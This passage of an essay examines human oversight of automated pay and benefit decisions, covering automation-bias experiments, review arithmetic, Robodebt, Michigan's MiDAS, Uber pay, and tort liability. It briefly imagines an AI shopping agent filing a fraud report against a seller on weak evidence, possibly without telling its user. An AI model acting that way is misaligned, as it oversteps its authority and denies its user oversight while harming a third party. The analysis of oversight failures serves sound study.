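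If the supervisor had the scan records in front of her, she would probably notice if the list said 829 instead of 892. She might well miss deletions made by a badly learned rule, which are more like the third kind of error. In the original Case A she sees only the total, so she cannot detect the twenty missing scans, however careful she is.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects experts too. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

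It also matters whether overseers judge a case before or after seeing the system's assessment. In an experiment reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rated the probability of a defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. In the last of three cases, a supposed AI system gave the opposite assessment to the one the statements supported. Of the participants who made their own judgement before seeing this assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

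The people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2% of them then gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of those who saw the assessment first, and the difference was no longer significant. Across both groups, only 25 of the 150 participants agreed with the machine, while 58 gave the right answer and 67 chose "medium". A bonus list has no middle option, so it is hard to say what those 67 would have done if they had been reviewing one.

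Warning people about an algorithm may do little to reduce its influence on them. *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023) summarises three experiments in which about 1,600 participants received advice and then had to choose between friendship and duty. An algorithm influenced them as much as an impartial human adviser did, even when they knew that its advice was based on the views of convicted criminals.

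However, frequent agreement with a machine does not prove automation bias. If a payroll program is right 98% of the time, an overseer should agree with it 98% of the time. Agudo and colleagues cite figures for RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classified as high-risk went on to reoffend. The officials may have been rubber-stamping its estimates, but we can't be sure from these figures, because someone can be a high risk and still not reoffend.

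The opposite failure is to overrule a machine without good reason. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, found more of this than of automation bias. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed or how much that applicant had repaid.

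About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that considered gender and nationality, favouring men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had and warned them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

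The professionals did not follow either AI very often, and they followed the two about equally. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. But they gained nothing financially from preferring the fair AI, which was the less accurate predictor in the researchers' checks.

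Although the professionals followed the generic AI only loosely, it still changed whom they chose. Those who decided without AI tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI did not, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as with none. An overseer's independence is therefore not enough to protect people. Overseers have to disagree with the AI mainly when it is wrong, and these professionals often disagreed for reasons of their own.

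*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline with the help of a computer-generated risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was an incorrect estimate of the risk, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They probably did better than Sele and Chugunova's students because they also knew what the caller had reported. This is good evidence that overseers can be selective about which scores they follow, though these staff were employed to assess each call, not to sign a list.

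### When the overseer gains from the error

An overseer may see that a machine's decision is unfair and still allow it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) studied this in *Algorithms as partners in crime*, using online experiments with a "power-to-take" game. Player A has 10 units of money, player B decides how many to take, and A keeps the rest.

In other versions, an algorithm or a third person also makes a request, y, and B receives the smaller of the two. Either request can therefore protect A from the other. Ostermaier and colleagues describe four versions:

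| Version | Order of requests | B receives | A keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | B only | x | 10 − x |
| Person checks B | B and player C at the same time | min(x, y) | 10 − min(x, y) |
| Algorithm checks B | B and the algorithm at the same time | min(x, y) | 10 − min(x, y) |
| B checks the algorithm | The algorithm first, then B | min(x, y) | 10 − min(x, y) |

In the last version, B is the human overseer. Suppose the algorithm requests 8. If B thinks that taking more than 3 would be unfair, he can request 3, and A keeps 7. If he requests 8, he receives 8 and A keeps 2. B has all the information, time and authority he needs, and the task requires no skill. He lacks only a financial reason to protect A, since he gives up one unit for every unit he saves for A.

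Krügel and colleagues found that people took advantage of the algorithm's bad decisions instead of correcting them. When participants knew that the algorithm's request would not limit their own, they requested more. The experiment does not fully show why. They may have felt that the algorithm shared the responsibility, or they may have taken its request as a sign of what was normal.

The researchers propose reversing the roles, so that the person decides and the machine acts as the check. B then requested similar amounts whether a machine or another person was checking him. The machine made him neither greedier nor more generous, so A gains extra protection only if the algorithm's request is low. But even a greedy algorithm does less harm as the check. If B requests 5 without knowing that the algorithm has requested 8, A loses 5. If B sees the 8 first and raises his request to 7, A loses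 7.

The supervisor in Case A isn't in B's position, because she doesn't keep the courier's 600 euros. A depot manager whose own bonus depends on keeping labour costs down would be in that position. Reversing the roles in that depot would mean that the manager drew up the bonus list and the software checked it against the scans and routes, blocking any refusal of a bonus while deliveries were unaccounted for. Ordinary employees have a weaker conflict of interest. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre experiment, HR and banking professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they saw their role as representing their employer, and they expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. An employee with that attitude will probably look harder for overpayments than for underpayments.

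### Ten thousand pay decisions

Even a motivated overseer has to deal with the fact that most of the decisions she checks are correct. Suppose a firm's software makes 10,000 pay decisions and 2% are wrong. The overseer spots 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct decisions. The results are as follows:

- Of the 200 wrong decisions, she catches 120 and misses 80.
- Of the 9,800 correct decisions, she flags 490.
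- She therefore flags 610 decisions, of which 120, or about one in five, are really wrong.

The effect of oversight depends on what the firm does with the flags. If someone recounts the scans for all 610 flagged decisions and corrects only the real errors, the number of wrong decisions falls from 200 to 80. If the firm reverses every flagged decision, it corrects 120 errors but creates 490 new ones, leaving 570 wrong decisions, nearly three times the original number. At these detection rates, reversing flagged decisions without a recount reduces errors only if more than about 7.7% of all decisions were wrong to begin with.

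If a first look takes one minute and a recount takes 15, the whole review takes about 319 hours, or 2.7 hours for each error caught. At 30 euros an hour, catching each error costs about 80 euros. From the firm's point of view, that is well worth paying to correct a missing bonus of 600 euros, but not to correct a shift that is 2.50 euros short.

A better machine makes the overseer's task more discouraging. The table assumes that she still spots 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct decisions:

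| Decisions that are wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 800 | 400 | 75% |
| 2% | 120 | 80 | 490 | 20% |
| 0.2% | 12 | 8 | 499 | 2% |

In the last row, she has to send about 43 decisions for a recount to find one error. Her colleagues in payroll will soon tire of her flags, and she will probably start to doubt them herself. The assumption that she stays equally alert is also optimistic. More than half the suggestions on which Beck and colleagues scored their participants were wrong, so participants were reminded that checking was worthwhile far more often than a supervisor who encounters one error in 500 decisions.

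A badly chosen performance target makes this worse. At an error rate of 2%, the overseer judges 9,430 of the 10,000 decisions correctly, or 94.3%. If she had approved everything without looking, she would have been right 98% of the time. A firm that measures her by accuracy or speed therefore rewards her for not checking.

The EDPS traces the underlying problem to a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, then ask the person to monitor whether it is working, which she called "an impossible task". That is too pessimistic for pay. The overseer in the example can't verify every decision, but a decision she flags is ten times as likely to be wrong as one picked at random (20% against 2%), so her flags are useful for choosing what to recount.

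### What improves detection

The best-tested improvement is to have overseers record a judgement before they see the machine's output. The experiment by Agudo and colleagues, which they repeated with 260 people and nine cases, supports this. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI was wrong, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had seen the AI's assessment. Agudo and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on replacing ingredients in meals, in which people who decided first coped better with an AI's errors.

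But judging first also made people less accurate when the AI was right. In the first experiment, the AI was right in two of the three cases, and 63.2% of people who saw its assessment first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. Much of the benefit of judging first also disappeared when people could revise their answers after seeing a wrong assessment. The firm should therefore keep the supervisor's first judgement and recount whenever it differs from the software's. The supervisor could estimate each courier's deliveries from the route plan before seeing the software's total. If she estimated 915 and the software counted 892, the firm would check the courier's scans, even if she later accepted the software's total.

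Random sampling needs no special vigilance. If the firm fully recounts 300 of the 10,000 decisions, it should find about six errors, which would suggest that between roughly 1% and 4% of all its decisions are wrong. This takes 75 hours and finds only 3% of the errors directly, but it can reveal errors that no overseer would flag, such as a plausible 892. If five of the six errors come from the same depot, the firm also knows where to look for the rest. Sampling therefore usefully supplements the overseer's flags and the recounts for couriers just below 900.

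A firm can also plant test errors, as airport scanners sometimes insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If it removes twenty scans from each of ten test records and the supervisor notices none, it has learned that her approval offers no protection against that fault. It is less clear whether planted errors also make people more alert. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the first three suggestions were all wrong for some participants and all right for others, but there was no significant difference in how well the two groups did on the next seven. However, nobody seems to have told the participants that the early suggestions were wrong. A firm could show its supervisor what she had missed. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study complained that they got no such feedback, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*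 (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on how independent the two reviewers are. If each catches 60% of the errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 168 of the 200, compared with 120 for one reviewer alone. They also raise about 956 false alarms if one flag is enough to trigger a recount. If both see the same screen with the same missing information, the second may catch none of the 80 errors the first missed. Giving the second reviewer different information, such as the routes, would be better than having them sign off on the same screen. None of the experiments described here tested second reviewers, so the argument for them rests on this arithmetic.

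Other popular measures have less support. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a chance of a 75-pence bonus, payable to the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The sum was small, and money can't help people see errors they don't understand. Explanations can even make decisions worse. EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of software. When its recommendation was wrong but came with a simple explanation, they chose less accurately. In the courier's case, the explanation "892 deliveries, below the threshold of 900" would be just as clear and unhelpful.

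Two of Beck and colleagues' findings suggest easy changes. Participants flagged fewer suggestions when they then had to enter the correct figure themselves. They therefore missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A firm that wants its supervisor to report doubts should let her flag a total with one click and have someone else recount it. People who were sceptical of AI also caught more errors than people who liked it, though they wrongly rejected more correct figures. Whoever championed the new payroll software therefore probably shouldn't be the one to check its output.

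### Blaming the person who signed

When the courier complains, the firm will find the supervisor's signature on the list. But she had 26 seconds for each of the 892 names, and more time would not have helped because she had no scans to check. Blaming her for missing the error would be unfair. It would make her a moral crumple zone, held responsible for the director's choices.

Whether a supervisor is to blame for missing an error depends on what she could see. If the list had shown 89 deliveries for a courier who worked full-time all month, anyone paying attention would have questioned it. For errors that are visible but less obvious, detection rates help set a fair standard. If trained people with the same screen and the same amount of time catch only three in ten errors of a certain kind, missing one is normal and is weak evidence of carelessness. It is more reasonable to blame a supervisor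 who misses far more planted errors than her colleagues, month after month, provided the firm gave her the same conditions.

She may still be at fault for signing. By signing, she tells the payroll department that someone has checked the list. If she knows that she can't detect missing scans and never mentions it, she is giving a false assurance, which is a different fault from overlooking an error. How serious it is depends on what would have happened to her if she had spoken up. The Polish advisers whose managers prohibited overruling had a much better excuse than someone whose manager would have listened. If she did warn the director, who told her to keep signing, most of the blame moves to the director.

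The director is usually the more appropriate person to hold accountable, because she decided what the supervisor would see and how much time the supervisor would have. She could have planted ten errors and found out in an afternoon that the check did not work. The EDPS warns against using a human in the process to deflect accountability, and does not hold individual overseers solely responsible for meeting the conditions of effective oversight. The supervisor may still owe the courier an answer in Kiener's sense, and an honest one would be useful to him, because if she explains that she saw only totals, he will know that nobody has checked his scans.

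The same reasoning applies to the shopper in Case B. Suppose his agent tells him that it will report the seller for fraud in ten minutes unless he cancels, and gives her low price as its only evidence. He has the time and authority to stop it, and he needs no expertise to see that a cheap lamp is weak evidence of a crime. If he reads the message and lets the report go ahead because he thinks the seller's problems are not his, he is to blame. If the agent files the report without telling him, he has no chance to catch the error and can be blamed only for the instruction he gave at the start.

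## Who answered when deployed systems got people's money wrong?

In the experiments, people lost a few euros at most and the researchers could see every mistake. Governments and companies have miscalculated real benefits and wages on a much larger scale, sometimes for years before admitting it. The best-documented case, from Australia, involved software hardly more sophisticated than the fixed-rule bonus program in Case A.

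### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The system spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had reported correctly. It demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't.

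Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight in a shop from July to December. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her income for the tax year is A$13,000, so averaging assigns her A$500 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real rules), the system calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of those 13 fortnights and bills her for A$2,600 that she does not owe.

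Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year, and many people on benefits don't. According to an article in Austaxpolicy, it serves students particularly badly because the tax and academic years don't coincide. The scheme also checked income as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so a person who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a café that had closed five years earlier.

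The software did what officials had designed it to do. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that averaging as the scheme used it was inaccurate and unlawful. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had already advised that the proposed use was unlawful. But the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. It was one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio. Like the supervisor in Case A, the ministers were approving a long list without the information that would have revealed the error.

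Later checks also failed to stop the scheme. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, after an official had misled the investigation. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous individual cases. Each decision could help the person who had appealed, but the department kept using averaging on everyone else.

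The error in Robodebt was publicly known long before the government acted on it. By the end of 2016, the press was reporting many complaints. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, warned about income averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the process were unlawful. By then, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the department had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

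### What Robodebt's victims received

The government cancelled the debts, refunded what it had collected, and in 2021 settled a class action for A$112 million. The judge who approved the settlement called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". However, *‘Shameful chapter’* (The New Daily, 2021) reports that he was not convinced the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He thought a blunder was usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy.

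The royal commission then uncovered evidence that officials had tried to mislead investigations, and the claimants' lawyers appealed. The Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the extra compensation at A$475 million, more than four times the first settlement of A$112 million. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. In this case, identifying what individual officials had known led to more compensation as well as more blame. If the inquiry had established only that a computer averaged people's incomes, the victims would probably have been left with the first settlement.

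The administrators expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but claimants who want an individual assessment won't start to receive money until mid-2028. Someone who got a false debt notice in 2016 could wait twelve years. Garbutt-Young puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements. Taxpayers bear that cost, including many of the people who received the notices.

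In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former public servants, including two former department heads, had breached the service's code of conduct. The royal commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials of the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister at the time and later prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* says that the anti-corruption commission attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice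 to shortcomings in the departments.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result. The commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt and could not use key admissions they had made to the commission.

Both corruption findings are about deceiving colleagues or investigators, not about sending people false debts. If the officials had openly proposed an unlawful formula and ministers had openly approved it, the victims would have lost just as much money, but there might have been no corruption to find. Robodebt is a clear case of the problem of many hands, in which responsibility is spread across many people. It is not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes, because anyone could have worked out by hand what the formula would do to a person with irregular work.

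### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had made a similar mistake two years earlier, but also accused people of fraud. In October 2013 it introduced a system called MiDAS, which compared claimants' reports with employers' records to find discrepancies. One of its methods, as a federal appeals court described it in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), was to spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. A man who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost his job would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including those when he truthfully reported no earnings.

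MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once they no longer needed benefits. If no answer arrived within ten days, the system could find the person guilty of fraud by default. The person then owed the supposed overpayment plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, so a false debt of $1,000 could become $5,000 before interest. The agency collected by seizing tax refunds and taking money from wages.

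Claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings later that year. In 2017 it published a review of 62,784 findings from the period. The results allow a rare comparison between decisions with and without human involvement:

| How the agency had decided | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

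Altogether, about 44,000 people or claims, 70% of the total, wrongly received a finding of fraud. Staff seem to have helped, since the error rate was about half as high when they took part. But nobody assigned cases to staff at random, so the ones they handled may have been different to begin with. Even if staff accounted for the whole difference, they still approved thousands of false accusations.

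Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state also agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, after the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that the claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. Other claimants sued individual officials and the companies that helped build the system. In 2019 the appeals court let the claim that officials had denied people a fair process go ahead, without deciding whether it was true.

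### When there is no correct fare

Australian and Michigan law determined what each claimant should have received, so a reviewer could compare the machine's figure with the correct one. Uber drivers often have nothing to compare their fares with. Under the old system, a driver who earned £1.20 a mile and 15 pence a minute could work out that a trip of eight miles and 25 minutes should pay £13.35. Now the app might offer £11 for the same trip. The driver can accept or decline the offer, but has no basis for saying that Uber miscalculated it.

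Kala (2025) describes how Uber replaced fixed rates with algorithmic pay in many American markets between March and September 2022. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reported that the new fares depended on "several factors" that the company did not fully disclose. In return, drivers could see the fare and the destination before accepting a trip, which they had been asking for.

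Drivers' main suspicion is that the algorithm learns how little each of them will accept. Kala calls this a conjecture, which assumes that drivers who turn down more offers would need higher ones to persuade them. If it were true, two drivers parked side by side could see different fares for the same trip, and the more desperate one would get the lower offer. Uber denies it, and a spokesperson told Computer Weekly that it was "categorically false" to suggest that the company sets individual prices from drivers' personal data (*Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’*).

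In September 2026 a Dutch non-profit foundation, Stichting WIE International, took Uber to court in Amsterdam, alleging that the company sets pay and allocates trips without human intervention, in breach of EU data-protection law. The foundation can therefore sue without proving that any particular fare was wrong, although it still has to show that drivers lost money. According to the official extract of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the case covers everyone who has driven at least one Uber trip since December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom. That is more than 240,000 people, according to the OECD's *Uber Drivers Sue Over Harmful Algorithmic Pay System* (2026).

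For that, it relies on a preliminary estimate it commissioned from the economics consultancy Oxera. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers earned less per hour than before, with an average loss of 7,508 euros a year. In the British data, 66.7% lost an average of £5,337. According to Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, affected drivers' hourly pay fell by 7.15 euros in the Netherlands and £3.44 in the UK, after inflation.

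These averages include only the drivers who lost. Spread over all the drivers in the Dutch data, the losses come to about 3,600 euros each, before subtracting whatever the other 52% gained. The foundation obtained the trip records through drivers' requests for their own data, and drivers who think they are earning less may be more likely to ask. The court will also have to separate the algorithm's effect from other changes since 2020, such as the pandemic and the number of drivers on the road. The estimate is one side's evidence, though none of this shows that it is too high.

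Uber told the French news agency AFP that it categorically rejected the allegations, though it had not yet seen the claim. In the AFP report, Noovo Info's *Uber visé par une action collective de chauffeurs à échelle européenne* (2026), a spokesperson says that drivers are completely free to refuse trips and that the percentage Uber takes has remained stable. The foundation's campaign page, Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, alleges that Uber sometimes takes more than half the fare. The court has decided nothing yet. (A separate fine of nearly 825 million euros, which the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports the Dutch data-protection authority imposed on Uber in August, also concerns automated decisions about drivers. Uber has said it will appeal.)

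If the drivers win, Innsworth Capital, the outside investor funding the case, can claim up to 25% of a driver's compensation unless the court makes Uber cover its fee. A driver awarded 7,508 euros could lose almost 1,900 of it. The claim names two Uber companies and no individual managers. Uber both developed the pay system and delegated pay decisions to it, so the drivers don't have to work out whether to pursue the system's developer or the company that used it.

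### Errors in ordinary payroll

Most pay errors involve much more ordinary software. In August 2026 the Federal Court of Australia, which had approved the new Robodebt settlement in June, acknowledged that it had underpaid some of its own casual staff. Carolino (2026), in *Federal Court acknowledges payroll configuration issue impacting some casual employees*, reports that the court had corrected the problem and notified oversight agencies. According to Neilson (2026), in *Federal Court admits to underpaying 248 employees*, the court was repaying 96 current employees and 152 former ones.

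A configuration error is a wrong setting in software that otherwise works. The maker supplies the settings and the employer or a consultant chooses them, so each can plausibly blame the other. Three out of five of the people underpaid had already left, and former employees have little reason to reread old payslips. If an employer corrects only future pay, they get nothing.

Timekeeping software can cause workers to lose pay even when the arithmetic is correct. The Federation of American Scientists warns that automatic deductions can quietly reduce the time a worker is paid for. Suppose a hospital's system deducts half an hour for lunch from every shift, and a nurse usually works through hers. She loses half an hour's pay each time unless she reports the missed break. The payroll calculation is correct for the hours it receives, so a supervisor who checks only the calculation will find nothing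 wrong.

The Federation also describes outside companies that sell scores for workers' reliability or risk, which can affect schedules and pay. If a worker is offered two fewer shifts a week because her score is wrong, her payslip will still correctly list the hours she worked. It won't show the error, which was made by a company she may never have heard of.

### Scoring every call

In British call centres, software increasingly assesses the quality of work as well as the time spent on it. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives at eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of the workers had their voices recorded constantly, typically with sentiment analysis, in which software evaluates their conversations with customers.

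Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that these scores could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. If a worker earns £1,800 a month plus a variable £300, a 40% cut in the variable part costs her £120, or just under 6% of her total pay. That is still a lot to lose when nobody will explain why. The researchers did not check the 40% figure against payroll records.

Employers can reasonably argue that the software scores every call, whereas a supervisor used to listen to a small sample and might happen to pick two bad ones. But scoring more calls reduces only the errors that vary from call to call. If the software deducts five points for a certain accent, a worker with that accent will still have an average five points too low after 400 calls. Many of the representatives suspected that the software was sensitive to accents and could disadvantage neurodiverse workers.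 Developers and managers usually replied that it analysed only the technical content of calls. Neither account settles the matter, but an employer could test for accent bias by having actors with different accents read the same script.

Some workers have seen their scores drop without explanation since the software arrived. In some call centres they can ask a manager to review a bad score, while in others this is difficult, and many managers seem to have little idea how the scores work. Workers disliked the software less where a manager could correct it. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the managers' corrections were right. A manager who doesn't understand the score can still listen to the call, which gives her better evidence than the supervisor in Case A had.

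### Did a human help, and who paid?

Human involvement helped most clearly in Michigan, but even there staff left a great many errors in place. The Australian checks failed for a reason that the experiments on overseers didn't test. Ministers and the Ombudsman relied on information from the departments whose scheme they were judging, and officials withheld the part that mattered. Better training would not have helped much. The tribunals had an independent source of information, because claimants could bring their own evidence, but they had no practical way to stop the scheme. An effective overseer of pay or benefits needs both independent information and a practical way to stop a scheme, and in Australia nobody used both until the scheme had run for four years.

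When people got money back, it came from the organisation that had used the automated system. In Australia and Michigan this was the government, which had also collected the false debts, so part of the payment was a return of what it had taken. The Australian department had designed its own scheme, so there was no obvious outside developer to sue. An organisation is also easier to find than an engineer and has more money than any official, so claimants would probably pursue it before any individual. Whom they sued is therefore weak evidence of who was most to blame.

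These cases are a poor guide to how often automated systems get pay wrong, because we know only about errors that came to light. People notice demands for money they do not owe, like those Robodebt and MiDAS sent, but they may not notice a missing bonus because they get no letter about it. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent false debts relative to underpayments like the courier's.

Cases exposed by courts or newspapers may make human oversight look worse than it is. Suppose 100 firms install faulty payroll software. In 40 of them, a supervisor notices within a month and the firm corrects everyone's pay. In 50, nobody ever notices, and in ten, the error grows until a court or a newspaper exposes it. A researcher who studied only those ten would find no supervisor who caught the error in time, although supervisors did so in 40 of the 100 firms. To learn the real proportion, someone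 would have to recalculate the pay at a random sample of firms, including those where nobody has complained.

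## Who has to pay under the law?

Whether an affected person gets the money back depends largely on their legal relationship with the delegator. The courier in Case A has a contract with the delivery firm, so he only has to show that he earned the bonus. The seller in Case B has no contract with the shopper whose agent reported her, so she has to rely on tort law. Tort law covers wrongs even between people who have no contract, but it often provides no compensation for purely financial losses.

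### The courier's claim

The courier can claim his 600-euro bonus as a debt, without proving that anyone was careless. The firm owes the money even if it tested the software, the supervisor did her best or the vendor caused the fault. If he is an employee, wage law usually gives him a similar claim. A benefit claimant is in a comparable position, because a statute creates the entitlement and a software error doesn't reduce it.

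Whether the courier can claim the bonus as a simple debt depends on the wording of the contract. If the firm promised the bonus for "900 deliveries recorded by the system", it could argue that it owes nothing because the system recorded 892. Other contracts leave bonuses to the employer's discretion. English courts don't let an employer use that discretion irrationally, and ignoring twenty real deliveries would be hard to defend, but the courier would then have to challenge the firm's reasoning instead of claiming a debt. Uber drivers who receive the fare they accepted can't claim that a promise was broken, which may be one reason the Amsterdam case relies on data-protection law.

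The courier probably can't sue the company behind the software. In *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC*, an employee in California sued her employer's payroll company, ADP, and lost. She argued that she could enforce the contract between her employer and ADP because it was partly for her benefit. Writing for the state's Supreme Court, Cantil-Sakauye (2019) rejected this claim, along with two claims in tort. According to Shepherd (2019), the court gave five reasons for refusing to impose a duty in tort, the first being that employees can already recover their full wages from their employer.

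That reason is convincing as long as the employer can pay. If the firm goes bankrupt, the courier loses the claim against it that was supposed to make a second claim unnecessary. EU countries must run guarantee funds that cover some of the wages insolvent employers owe, but self-employed couriers usually have no such protection.

The firm can claim from the vendor only the extra costs of the error, such as the hours its staff spent recounting scans, and the vendor's contract may well cap those. It cannot claim the 600 euro bonus, because it would have owed that even if the software had worked perfectly.

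### Why tort law treats lost money differently

Lawyers call the seller's loss pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. In a 1973 English case, *Spartan Steel v. Martin*, workmen carelessly cut a power cable and shut down a metal factory for more than 14 hours. The factory recovered £368 for metal damaged in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 of profit on four more batches it had no power to melt, because that loss, though caused by the same carelessness, did not follow from damage to the factory's property.

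Judges and scholars defend the rule in several ways. One argument is that financial losses spread without any natural limit. A cut cable can cost every business on the street money, then their suppliers and customers, so a moment's carelessness could lead to liability far out of proportion to the fault. Another is that one business's loss is often another's gain. The seller's customers bought their lamps elsewhere, so other shops gained much of what she lost, whereas a physical injury brings no such gain to others. A third is that competition constantly and legitimately costs people money, and that those who want protection can often arrange it by contract.

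These arguments fit Case B badly. The agent accused one named seller, so there is no risk of many claimants. She also could not have protected herself by contract, because she never dealt with the shopper. The argument about other shops' gains is better, but it shows only that society as a whole lost less than she did, not why she should bear the loss.

Even with a valid claim, she wouldn't recover the full 600 euros in lost sales, because damages cover lost profit. If the lamps cost her 400 euros and she can still sell them, she has lost about 200 euros.

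### Exceptions to the rule

Not every country has this rule. French law generally requires people to compensate for damage caused by their fault, with no separate exclusion for pure economic loss. A French court would therefore focus on whether the shopper was at fault and whether his fault directly caused the loss. English and German law are more restrictive, but both have exceptions.

English law allows a claim when the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's financial interests. In *Spring v. Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that an employer must take reasonable care when writing a reference for a former employee, whose future earnings may depend on it. The Canadian tribunal that ruled against Air Canada over its chatbot relied on a related idea, negligent misrepresentation. An employer that lets software write its references could therefore owe damages for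 lost wages. This exception probably doesn't help the seller, because the shopper never took on responsibility for the seller's business.

False statements are a more promising basis for liability. Under the German Civil Code, someone who spreads a false statement of fact that is likely to harm another person's earnings may have to pay if they should have known it was false, even if they didn't. "This seller takes money and sends nothing" would be such a statement. But the code exempts people who don't know that a statement is false if they or the recipient have a legitimate interest in it, and a marketplace has an obvious interest in hearing about fraud. English defamation law similarly protects many honest reports to someone with good reason to receive them. Both exceptions make sense for people who might otherwise be afraid to report a crime, but they are less attractive when an agent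 can file a thousand reports without anyone thinking about whether they are true.

The law also treats deliberate harm differently. If the shopper had told his agent to ruin the seller with an accusation he knew was false, she would have a much better claim in both England and Germany. Legislators can also require compensation for certain financial losses, as they have for those caused by job discrimination and breaches of EU data-protection law.

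### Is the shopper liable for what his agent did?

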